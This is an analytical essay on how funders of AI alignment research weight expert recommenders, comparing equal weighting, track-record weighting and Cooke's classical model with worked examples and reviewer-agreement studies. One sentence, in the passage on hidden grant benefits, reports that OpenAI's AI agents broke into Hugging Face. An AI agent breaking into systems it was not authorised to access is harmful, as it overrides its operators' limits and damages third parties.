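# Weighting expert recommenders when judging the value of alignment research proposals

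## Why funders rely on recommenders and why their record is hard to check

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with people still able to oversee and correct them. This definition follows *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute adds that methods good enough for today's models may fail on more capable ones. Some researchers study what the internal parts of a trained model do (interpretability), some build tests for dangerous behaviour, and some work on mathematical theory that isn't tied to a particular model. Much of this work depends on grants from governments, foundations and rich individuals.

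The people who hold the money are often badly placed to judge proposals, so they rely on recommenders. A recommender is a person or an AI system whose judgement of proposals a funder uses; some funders say evaluator. According to thezvi, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, most of the donors now arriving will be very busy people whose expertise lies in other fields. Foundations with their own expert staff also depend on recommenders, because the staff fill that role for whoever owns the money, and such staff are scarce. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that there are too few grantmakers and that the job takes a rare mix of domain expertise, an eye for talent and strategic judgement.

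The number of applications makes proposals harder to judge. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, after outside experts and a moderation board had reviewed the full proposals. The blogger thezvi has served four times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds with the investor Jaan Tallinn. The 2026 round had over 200 applications, and each recommender was expected to work 30 hours, which is less than nine minutes per application if spread evenly. thezvi worked more than 30 hours and still felt very short of time. It is also hard for a funder to judge quality from the application alone. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that connects donors with recommenders, warns of "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad, and notes that applicants have every incentive to pitch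 themselves aggressively.

The sums are still modest by the standards of the AI industry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, with six recommenders on its main track. In 2025, about 86% of its $34 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Lightcone Commons expected to move around $20 million in its first round, and Manifund, which gives individual recommenders their own budgets, hopes to raise $5 million for 2026. Much more may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since done so, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes.

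### What a proposal is worth

The value of a proposal is the expected good it does compared with not funding it. If G stands for the good in the world, as the funder sees it, then

V = E[G | funded] − E[G | not funded].

Dividing V by the cost gives value per dollar, which is the number a funder with a fixed budget wants to compare across proposals.

The second term is easy to forget. A superb project may be a poor use of a grant if somebody else would have paid for it anyway. Suppose the project does an amount of good B if it goes ahead, another funder would step in with probability q, and that funder would otherwise spend the money on something that does an amount of good W. Then the grant's value is V = (1 − q)B + qW. With B = 10, W = 3 and q = 0.8, the grant is worth 4.4, less than half the value of the project itself. The second term also includes whatever the researchers would have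 done with those years if they hadn't taken the grant.

V is also a single number that combines different kinds of judgment. One of thezvi's complaints about SFF is that recommenders must reduce many conflicting considerations to one figure, the value of the next dollar. Two recommenders can disagree about V because they expect different outcomes or because they have different values. Outcomes can correct a wrong expectation, but they can't settle a difference in values.

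### Three recommenders who disagree

Suppose a funder has $200,000 and three proposals, P, Q and R, each for $100,000. Three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Cho, score the proposals' value per dollar on a common scale, where a 6 means twice as much value as a 3.

| Recommender | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cho | 2 | 9 | 4 |

The funder has enough money for two of the three proposals. Ana and Ben roughly agree and both put Q last, while Cho puts Q far ahead of the others. Cho may understand something about Q that Ana and Ben have missed, or may be wrong. The funder cannot tell which from the scores, but still has to decide each recommender's weight, which is the share their opinion gets of an average, a vote or a budget.

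Equal weighting averages the recommenders' judgements, giving each the same weight. It doesn't require or use any knowledge of who judges well, so the best judge has no more influence than the worst.

Performance weighting weights each recommender by their measured accuracy on earlier questions or test questions. It can make better use of a strong judge if the funder has answers to score against and skill on those questions carries over to the proposals being judged.

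A funder can delegate part of its budget to a recommender, who spends it according to their own ranking. The recommender's weight is then the amount of money they control. Manifund's recommenders work this way, and the "S-process" that SFF and Lightcone Commons use is a more elaborate version.

A funder who wants anything other than equal weights needs some evidence about the recommenders. The word "calibration" is confusing here because it has two uses. Forecasters call an expert well calibrated if things the expert gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Roger Cooke, who developed a widely used form of performance weighting, calls this property statistical accuracy. Calibrating the weights, by contrast, means setting or correcting each recommender's share based on evidence of their accuracy.

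Suppose that one alignment project in ten produces a tool that other researchers adopt. A recommender who gives every proposal a 10% chance of doing so has excellent statistical accuracy but is no help in choosing between P, Q and R. A funder who looked only at statistical accuracy would give this recommender a large weight, and the weights would be badly calibrated. Equal weights, however, may be well calibrated if the evidence does not separate one recommender from another.

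### Why the outcome comes late or never

The natural way to get that evidence would be to wait, see how much good each grant did, and compare the result with each recommender's prediction. Manifund has tried something like this with its grants from 2023 onwards. Its leading example is Timaeus, an alignment research group that received $143,000 from four Manifund recommenders in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that the early grant, if treated as a stake in a start-up, grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on the whole programme to date.

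This is real evidence, and few funders publish anything comparable. But the growth was in funding, which is a proxy outcome, meaning something observable that stands in for the true value of the research. Coefficient Giving's grant reflects what a second set of grantmakers expect from Timaeus, and they face much the same uncertainty as the first set did. So after three years, the best-looking success in the sample still rests largely on predictions about the research's value. Manifund also chose the cases itself, for a fundraising post.

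One reason for the wait is that a result often has to pass through several steps before it is useful. UK AISI's first cohort includes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of advanced AI. Before that work can prevent any harm, the theory has to yield a usable principle, a developer or regulator has to adopt it, and the AI systems it describes have to exist and behave roughly as the theory assumes. Any of these could fail to happen for reasons unrelated to the quality of the proposal. Another project in the cohort aims to lay groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems, which can't be properly tested until such a system exists.

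It is also hard to compare a grant with not funding, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the funder had said no. Manifund's recommenders gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive scheming, between August and December 2023. Apollo has since grown from eight people to about forty and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Manifund concedes that this grant is less exciting than some of the others, since Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Manifund puts the return at about ten times, using an estimate of what Apollo raised from investors in 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much of Apollo's later work depended on the extra $335,000.

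The effects of small early grants look easier to judge, but they are still hard to measure. In October 2023 the recommender Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of research by Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness and would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later Long founded an organisation, Eleos AI, that has raised more than $2 million. In his final report he called the grant "absolutely clutch", and he is probably right. But the evidence for what would have happened without the money is Long's word and a plausible story, and a funder who wanted to score Becker against other recommenders would have to estimate how much difference the grant made.

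Some of a grant's benefit may also be hidden from the funder. Alignment research does much of its good when the companies that build AI systems use it, and a company can do so without telling anyone. Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia, a set of open-source interpretability tools that one of its 2023 grants helped to start. If either company had built its own version of the idea in-house, the grant might have done as much good, and Manifund might never have heard of it. Whether such use becomes public can depend on accidents. Stan describes an unusually visible case involving Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving supports with $36 million. OpenAI brought Redwood in after OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

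Success is also hard to check when it means preventing harm. Another Manifund grant, of $190,000, helped pay for the WMDP benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions that measures how much a model knows about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models now use it as their standard test. Funders can easily observe this use, but they can't observe the attacks that failed to happen because a model had lost the relevant knowledge.

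Counting years without a disaster does not help much either. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of some catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which would be an enormous achievement. A year without the catastrophe has a probability of 99% with the safeguard and 98% without it, so one such year favours the view that the safeguard works by odds of only 99 to 98. If the years are independent, it would take about 68 of them in a row for the evidence to reach two to one.

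A grant can also do harm, and the same result may bring both the harm and the benefit. One UK AISI project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, studies optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want to make the outcome of training more predictable and so easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. A faster optimiser is useful to anyone who trains models, including people with no interest in steering them. If the project works on both counts, its value depends on how much safety the predictability adds and how much the speed takes away by bringing more powerful systems closer. Nobody will observe those two quantities separately. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab makes a related point in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) about hacking skills, which help defenders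 patch software and attackers exploit it. The company considers it an open question whether training can strengthen the defensive skills while barely improving the offensive ones, and will support research on it. Recommenders have to guess at such effects when they score a proposal.

Unsurprisingly, experts disagree about grants even in hindsight. Manifund lists its interpretability grants among its best. In the comments on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a user called Buck judges that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that those tools serve, was probably quite bad for AI safety overall, because of what the people who went into it could have done instead. Manifund and Buck could agree on how much researchers use the tools and still give the second term of V different values.

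Braun wants to celebrate researchers who took on ambitious directions that did not work out, since some of those directions were good bets at the time. A funder who marks recommenders down for every failed project will push them towards safe ones. But other failures were bad bets from the start, and it is hard to tell the two apart. Braun planned to list the people he had in mind but dropped the idea because he was uncomfortable deciding whom to include without a more thorough analysis.

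Even a funder who could observe value perfectly would have little data on each recommender. Manifund calls giving "hits-based", meaning that a few grants produce most of the good, and each recommender makes few grants. SFF changes its recommenders from round to round, though some return. Suppose one in twenty of an ordinary recommender's grants is a hit, and one in ten of a better recommender's. After ten grants each, the ordinary recommender has a 60% chance of having no hits, and the better one has a 35% chance.

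## Giving every recommender the same weight

Averaging the three scores gives P 4.33, Q 4.0 and R 5.0, so a funder who weights Ana, Ben and Cho equally pays for R and P but not Q. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also computes an average, which it calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

In the example, the margin is small. Equal weighting gives Cho 33%. If Ana and Ben split the rest, Q overtakes P once Cho's weight exceeds 4/11, or about 36%, and ranks first once it exceeds 44%. A funder with even a modest reason to trust Cho more would therefore fund Q instead of P.

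### How averaging cancels errors

Suppose each score is the proposal's true value plus an error. The errors average zero over many proposals, and each recommender's error has variance s², so s is the size of a typical error. Any two recommenders' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The error of the mean is the sum of the n individual errors, divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n terms that average s² and n(n − 1) cross terms that average rs². So

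Var(mean) = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With r = 0 this is s²/n, and six recommenders cut the typical error by about 60%, compared with only about a quarter when r = 0.5. In general, n recommenders do as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) fully independent ones. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression for equally good experts who state probabilities, and points out that it can never exceed 1/r.

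| Correlation r | 3 recommenders | 6 recommenders | 12 recommenders | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Writing the variance as rs² + (1 − r)s²/n makes the ceiling easier to see. The second term comes from the recommenders' private errors and shrinks as the panel grows, while the first comes from the error they share and doesn't depend on n.

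People who can judge alignment proposals come from a fairly small field, so r is unlikely to be near zero. They may have worked for the same few organisations, and they read many of the same posts. If Ana and Ben both doubt Q's research agenda because of one persuasive but mistaken essay, the same mistake enters the average twice. This can also happen when several recommenders get their impression of an applicant from one mutual friend. The funder can't measure r directly without knowing the true values.

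It can still choose the panel with r in mind. With six insiders and r = 0.5, the mean has a variance of 0.58s². Adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs lowers the variance to 0.45s², whereas adding more insiders could never lower it below 0.5s².

### How far grant reviewers agree

Agreement between reviewers is much easier to study than accuracy, because nobody has to wait to see how the research turns out. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. It is also the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals. At 0, all of the variation comes from other things, such as who the reviewer was or the day they scored the proposal.

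Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most discouraging result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reliability was exactly 0, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14.

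Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, think people have read too much into that zero. NIH had funded all 25 applications, which put them in roughly the top 18%. When proposals are nearly equal in quality, reliability drops even if the reviewers are as good as before, because there are few differences for them to agree on. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, they found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept fewer than the best-rated 70%, reliability fell to zero. This probably exaggerates the effect, because they picked the top applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured.

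Their argument is fair to reviewers but not very reassuring to funders. UK AISI made its final choice from a shortlist, which is exactly the sort of narrow range in which agreement collapses. Equal-weight averages may be decent at throwing out weak proposals and poor at ranking the finalists. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* gives figures that fit this: pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the top ones. (Some of that gap is automatic if most scores fall short of the funding line.)

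Two other studies give a better idea of how many reviewers a stable average needs. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used reviews by 412 scientists of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had won funding at the first attempt. Each proposal had about 26 reviews. Three reviewers, the usual number at NIH, gave a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews they gathered from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

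If one review has reliability p, the average of n reviews has reliability np/(1 + (n − 1)p). This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it makes the studies comparable. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75.

| Study | Proposals | One review | Average of three | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25 funded NIH applications | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
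| Forscher and colleagues | 48 NIH applications, half funded at first attempt | 0.08 | 0.2 | 36 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 Norwegian applications | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 8–14 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 NIH applications of every quality | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |

Six recommenders, the number on SFF's main track, would reach 0.57 to 0.71 if they agreed as well as the Norwegian reviewers do. That is respectable, but the Norwegian reviewers mostly assess established sciences, using published criteria, and alignment recommenders may well agree less.

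By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of European Union research fellowships and training grants, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. But reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree closely without distinguishing between the proposals. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest disagreement in points and the lowest reliability.

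More importantly, a reliable average can still be wrong. The shared errors behind r raise reliability because they make reviewers agree more. In Forscher and colleagues' data, NIH reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because past papers and grants are easy to count. Those counts are a questionable guide to whether a new idea is good.

### Why estimated weights often lose

Equal weights ignore whatever the funder knows about which recommenders are accurate. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger showed how to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. But in the half-century of research that *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) surveys, the simple average has repeatedly matched or beaten more sophisticated weighting schemes, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle.

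The usual explanation needs only two recommenders. Say their errors are independent, with variances a and b, and the first gets weight w. The combined error has variance w²a + (1 − w)²b, which is smallest at w* = b/(a + b). At any other weight,

V(w) = ab/(a + b) + (a + b)(w − w*)².

The last term is the error added by using a weight other than the best one, w*. With equal weights, it is (a + b)(½ − w*)². A funder who estimates the weight from past errors gets some ŵ that is too high or too low by chance, so the added error is (a + b)E[(ŵ − w*)²] on average. Equal weights therefore do better whenever ŵ tends to be further from w* than ½ is.

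Let the recommenders' error variances be a = 1 and b = 1.5, so the first recommender is better. The best weight on the first recommender is 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.600, while equal weights give 0.625. Knowing the best weight exactly therefore reduces the variance by only 4%. Now suppose the funder has seen each recommender's true error on ten past grants, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The estimated weight will typically be off by about 0.14, and the average variance will be about 0.65, which is worse than with equal weights. The funder would need a little over twenty such grants per recommender for estimated weights to do as well as equal weights. An alignment funder is unlikely to know the true value of even one grant.

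The best weights are harder to estimate for larger panels. The general solution is w = Σ⁻¹1/(1′Σ⁻¹1), where Σ is the table of error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. For six recommenders, Σ contains 21 separate numbers to estimate. The potential gain over equal weights doesn't necessarily grow to match. For example, if everyone has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the best weights are equal.

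*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes this explanation. It reports that, to a first approximation, estimating the weights adds no variability to the usual statistic for comparing forecasts. On this view, uncertainty in the forecasting models is much larger than any difference the weights make. But the approximation is for large samples, and a funder with ten grants per recommender has a small one.

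Genre and colleagues (2013) tested a range of weighting methods on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found "only a very modest case" for anything but equal weights (quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). Some methods looked promising, but their advantage became unclear once the data included the financial crisis. Economic forecasters regularly learn the right answers, so estimated weights had a much better chance of beating equal weights here than they would with alignment grants.

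Other methods can beat the simple average. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that it does well partly because researchers usually screen out bad forecasters before they start, and that its performance can change a lot when someone adds a poor or redundant one. They also suspect publication bias, since few people write up cases where the simple average did badly. For a funder, choosing the panel may therefore matter more than choosing the weights.

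The method in Su, Guo and Zhang's *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) beats the simple average when forecasting Walmart sales and the American economy. It pulls the weights towards values based on past accuracy, and also gives less weight to forecasters who are far from the others on the current question. The second adjustment would be risky for a research funder, because it would cut Cho's weight on Q for disagreeing with the other recommenders. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an outlier may have valuable private information, which is one reason they include past accuracy. Tests of Cooke's weights, which use calibration questions in place of the missing track records, are the other serious challenge to equal weights.

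### A survey of people in AI grantmaking

A small piece of evidence comes from a blogger's survey of readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in AI grantmaking. The blogger asked them to value things a donor might buy relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses, dropping most of the others for failing a comprehension check. The median answer was that $1 million held by a good grantmaker was worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 each.

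The blogger then tried weighting the answers by respondents' experience and by how much the blogger respected and trusted them. Neither this nor separating policy people from technical people changed the results enough to be interesting.

This is roughly what we would expect if the trusted respondents' opinions were spread much like everyone else's. It can't show that they were no more accurate, since nobody knows the right answers. It is also weak evidence that weights don't matter. With 50 answers ranked by size, the 95% interval for the median runs from about the 18th to the 33rd, and the blogger warned that the answers behind the $125,000 figure varied widely. A fairly large effect of weighting could go undetected within that range. The result also doesn't carry over to a panel of three, where giving Cho a few percentage points more weight changes which project gets $100,000.

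Reweighting would also do little to correct any error that all the respondents shared. They valued a five-percentile improvement in American AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. One commenter on the survey found this wildly too low and blamed a shared tendency among the respondents to overrate the alignment community relative to the US government. Others replied that the question was too vague to settle.

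### Scales, near-duplicates and outvoted specialists

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Cho's scores run from 2 to 9 and Ben's only from 2 to 6, so Cho moves the averages more. The standard remedy is to normalise the scores by subtracting each recommender's own mean and dividing by their own standard deviation. In the example, the normalised averages are 0.37 for R, 0.10 for P and −0.47 for Q. Q was just behind P on the raw scores and is now far behind.

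Whether normalising is an improvement depends on why Cho's scores are so spread out. Some people just tend to use big numbers. But the scale is supposed to measure value per dollar, and Cho may believe that Q is worth four and a half times as much as P. If a few grants produce most of the good, funders most want to hear opinions like this, and normalising erases them.

Harshness is a separate problem from spread. A recommender who takes two points off everything doesn't change the ranking if everyone scores every proposal, because every average falls by the same amount. But SFF's recommenders have too little time to read every application properly. If they score different subsets, a proposal can lose because harsh recommenders scored it. Normalising each recommender's scores corrects for this only if the subsets are about equally good. Otherwise it penalises proposals that were scored alongside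 strong ones.

The evidence on how much normalising helps is mixed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university report on Pier's study, quotes the team's surprise that reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Normalising might partly correct for that difference. But Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that normalising every score within reviewers reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Their reviewers all used a scale from 1 to 7, though, and an open-ended scale for value per dollar leaves more room for personal scoring habits.

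Near-duplicate recommenders can do more damage. If a fourth recommender who thinks exactly like Cho joins the panel, the averages become P 3.75, Q 5.25 and R 4.75. Q goes from last to first although the funder has learned nothing new. If the fourth thinks like Ana instead, Q drops to 3.25. Whoever picks the panel can therefore decide the result without changing the weights, perhaps without noticing. Two AI recommenders built on the same model could have the same effect. A funder can group obvious duplicates and give each group one share, but it has to guess who belongs together. Forecasters have a more principled method, which excludes pairs with highly correlated past errors, but it again requires known outcomes.

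The opposite problem arises when one person knows much more than the others. Suppose Cho is the only specialist in Q's area. If all three have independent errors, the equal average beats Cho's score alone only while Ana's and Ben's typical error is less than twice Cho's. Beyond that, the funder would do better to use only Cho's score for Q. Trimming, a common protection against extreme forecasts, makes the problem worse. Dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves the middle one, which is 5 for P, 2 for Q and 5 for R, so Cho's high score for Q is discarded.

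Letting people abstain on proposals they don't understand is an easy partial fix. Discussion is another, since Cho could explain what the others have missed. But discussion also lets a confident speaker pull everyone towards the same mistake, which raises r. Earlier research summarised in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. If the funder collects independent scores before anyone talks, it at least has a record of who changed their mind.

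Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their subject expertise to agree more than general panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement. Perhaps experts notice more things to argue about, or perhaps they get the most complicated applications. Either way, the finding is a reason to hesitate before giving specialists extra weight across the board. A funder who defers to Cho on Q should consider that a second specialist might have given it a 3.

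## Weighting recommenders by their track record

Suppose the funder believes Cho is a better judge than Ana or Ben, and gives Cho a weight of 60% and the other two 20% each. The weighted averages are then 3.4 for P, 6.0 for Q and 4.6 for R, so the funder pays for Q and R instead of P and R. Performance weighting uses the recommenders' earlier answers to decide whether Cho deserves the extra weight.

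### The log-odds rule

The theory is simplest for yes/no votes. Say each recommender votes on whether a proposal is good enough to fund, and is right with probability p, which theorists call the voter's competence. If yes and no are equally likely in advance and the voters make their mistakes independently, each yes vote multiplies the odds that yes is correct by that voter's p/(1 − p), and each no vote divides the odds by the same ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the most accurate rule is a weighted vote in which each voter gets

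w = log(p / (1 − p)).

A recommender who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, because the funder would do better to do the opposite of what they recommend.

*Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) applies the rule to five experts, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%.

| Expert's competence | Optimal weight | Agreement with a judge who is right 60% of the time | Weight from agreement |
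|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (three experts) | 0.41 each | 52% | 0.08 each |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 58% | 0.32 |

The best expert's optimal weight is larger than the other four weights combined, so that expert decides every vote and the group is right 90% of the time. With equal weights, the group is right only 82% of the time, so in this case the funder would do better to ask only the best expert.

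Of course, the funder doesn't know anyone's competence. Abramowitz and Mattei therefore consider a judge who never learns the right answers and rates each expert by how often the two of them agree. A judge of competence q and an expert of competence p agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½).

A judge who is barely better than a coin toss gets almost the full benefit of the optimal weights. When q is 0.6, each expert's apparent advantage over a coin toss is a fifth of the real one, but the experts' weights stay in the right order and roughly the right proportions. With the weights in the last column, the other four experts can outvote the best one only if they all agree, and the group is right 89.8% of the time.

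This would help funders who are mediocre judges of alignment research, but it depends on strong assumptions. The experts must make their mistakes independently of one another and of the judge. If Ana and the funder share a mistaken belief, they will agree more often, and the funder will mistake this agreement for competence. A judge who is right less than half the time will rank the experts backwards. Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that several imperfect judges can together find the optimal weights, but only if their errors about each expert cancel out in a particular way. They concede that this may not be realistic. Judges who are right more than half the time but rate experts by agreement all underrate the good ones, so their errors wouldn't cancel.

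The example also gives the judge the exact agreement rates. A real judge would have to estimate them by counting agreements, and would need about 460 votes before the gap between 52% and 58% was twice its standard error. Two rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund would not supply that many, even if every recommender voted on every application.

### How Cooke's classical model sets the weights

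Voting discards a lot of what recommenders know. Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead scores experts on how well they state their uncertainty about quantities. Analysts have used it for volcanic hazards, nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, where, as in alignment, somebody has to decide long before the answer is known. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) sets out the details.

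The analyst starts by asking the experts calibration questions from their field, usually about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert states the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. (Some studies ask for five values.) The three values create four bins, and if the expert's probabilities are right, the truth falls into them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

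The analyst then counts how many true answers fell into each bin. If there are N questions, sₖ is the share of answers in bin k and pₖ is the share that the expert's probabilities imply, the mismatch is

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where an empty bin adds nothing. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. It is a p-value: the chance of a mismatch this bad if the expert's probabilities were right. Scores near zero are bad.

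An expert could score well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains everyone's stated values and the truth, and extends it at each end, usually by 10%. If bin k covers a fraction rₖ of the extended range, the expert's information on the question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ). The analyst averages this over all the questions. Doubling the information roughly corresponds to halving the width of the expert's ranges.

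An expert's raw weight is statistical accuracy times information, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. Dividing each raw weight by the total makes the weights add up to one. Here is an invented case with ten questions and no cutoff.

| Recommender | True answers in each bin | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 | | | | |
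| Ana | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Ben | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 0.075 | 1.60 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Cho | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 60% |

For Cho, T = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.5 ln 1.11) ≈ 1.5, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.68. Ana and Ben gave narrower ranges, but the truth fell outside them four times out of ten, when it should have done so about once. By design, their extra information doesn't make up for this, because statistical accuracy often varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information usually varies by a factor of less than three.

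Finally, the analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the question of interest. The mean of the pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' means. So if the three recommenders' scores for P, Q and R are expected values, the pool's expected values are the 3.4, 6.0 and 4.6 above.

The cutoff has a large effect. At 0.05 all three recommenders stay in. At 0.08 Ben drops out and Cho's weight rises to 75%, and at 0.2 Cho has all the weight. Cooke's theory requires some cutoff to ensure that, in the long run, experts get their best score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cutoff should be. The standard version picks the cutoff that gives the pool the best score on the calibration questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in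 Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions, and two surgical residents together received 93% of the weight. The pooled estimates of 30-day mortality ranged from 12% to 51% across the cases, compared with 21% to 63% under equal weights.

Weights based on ten questions are also fragile. If one true answer had fallen just below Cho's 5% value instead of just above it, Cho's statistical accuracy would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.24, and Cho's weight from 60% to 35%. Cho's weight must be at least a little over 36% for Q to beat P, so the funder would have paid for P instead. A second such answer would have cut Cho's weight to 7%, or to zero if the funder used a statistical accuracy cutoff of 0.05. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but thinks this is a reasonable compromise because the differences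 usually are large and more questions would burden the experts.

It's also debatable whether a funder should reward statistical accuracy. Cooke describes two weather forecasters who each give 100 days a 5% chance of rain, another 100 days a 15% chance, and so on up to 95%. The first forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, since it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days, and so on. With the second, it never rains on days given less than a 50% chance and always rains on the rest. A standard scoring rule, which scores each forecast separately, gives the second forecaster the better score. Cooke considers this a serious flaw in the rule because the second forecaster's probabilities are so far off. But a funder who has to pick the best proposals would want the second forecaster, who separates the wet days from the dry ones perfectly.

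### The dispute over whether the weights work

The largest set of tests is in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), co-written by the method's inventor. It compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. When the pooled judgments were scored on the same questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke recognise that this is an easy test, because the method chooses the weights to do well on those questions.

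A fair test needs new questions, but the quantities of interest in these studies rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the pools on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times information) in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.1%. On average, though, performance weights scored only 1.4 times as high as equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the original questions.

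Performance weights scored about twice as high as equal weights on information but only about three-quarters as high on statistical accuracy. The performance-weighted pool had the higher overall score because its distributions were narrower, but it was somewhat overconfident compared with the equal-weight pool. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable range for a safety calculation, but a funder who ranks proposals by expected value gains little from a narrower distribution unless its centre is also closer to the truth.

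Robert Clemen had raised the problem of new questions in 2008. He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the others, and used those weights to predict the one he had removed. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng then applied the same technique to 28 studies, and the results favoured performance weights. Their second analysis, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), covered 40 studies and found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights.

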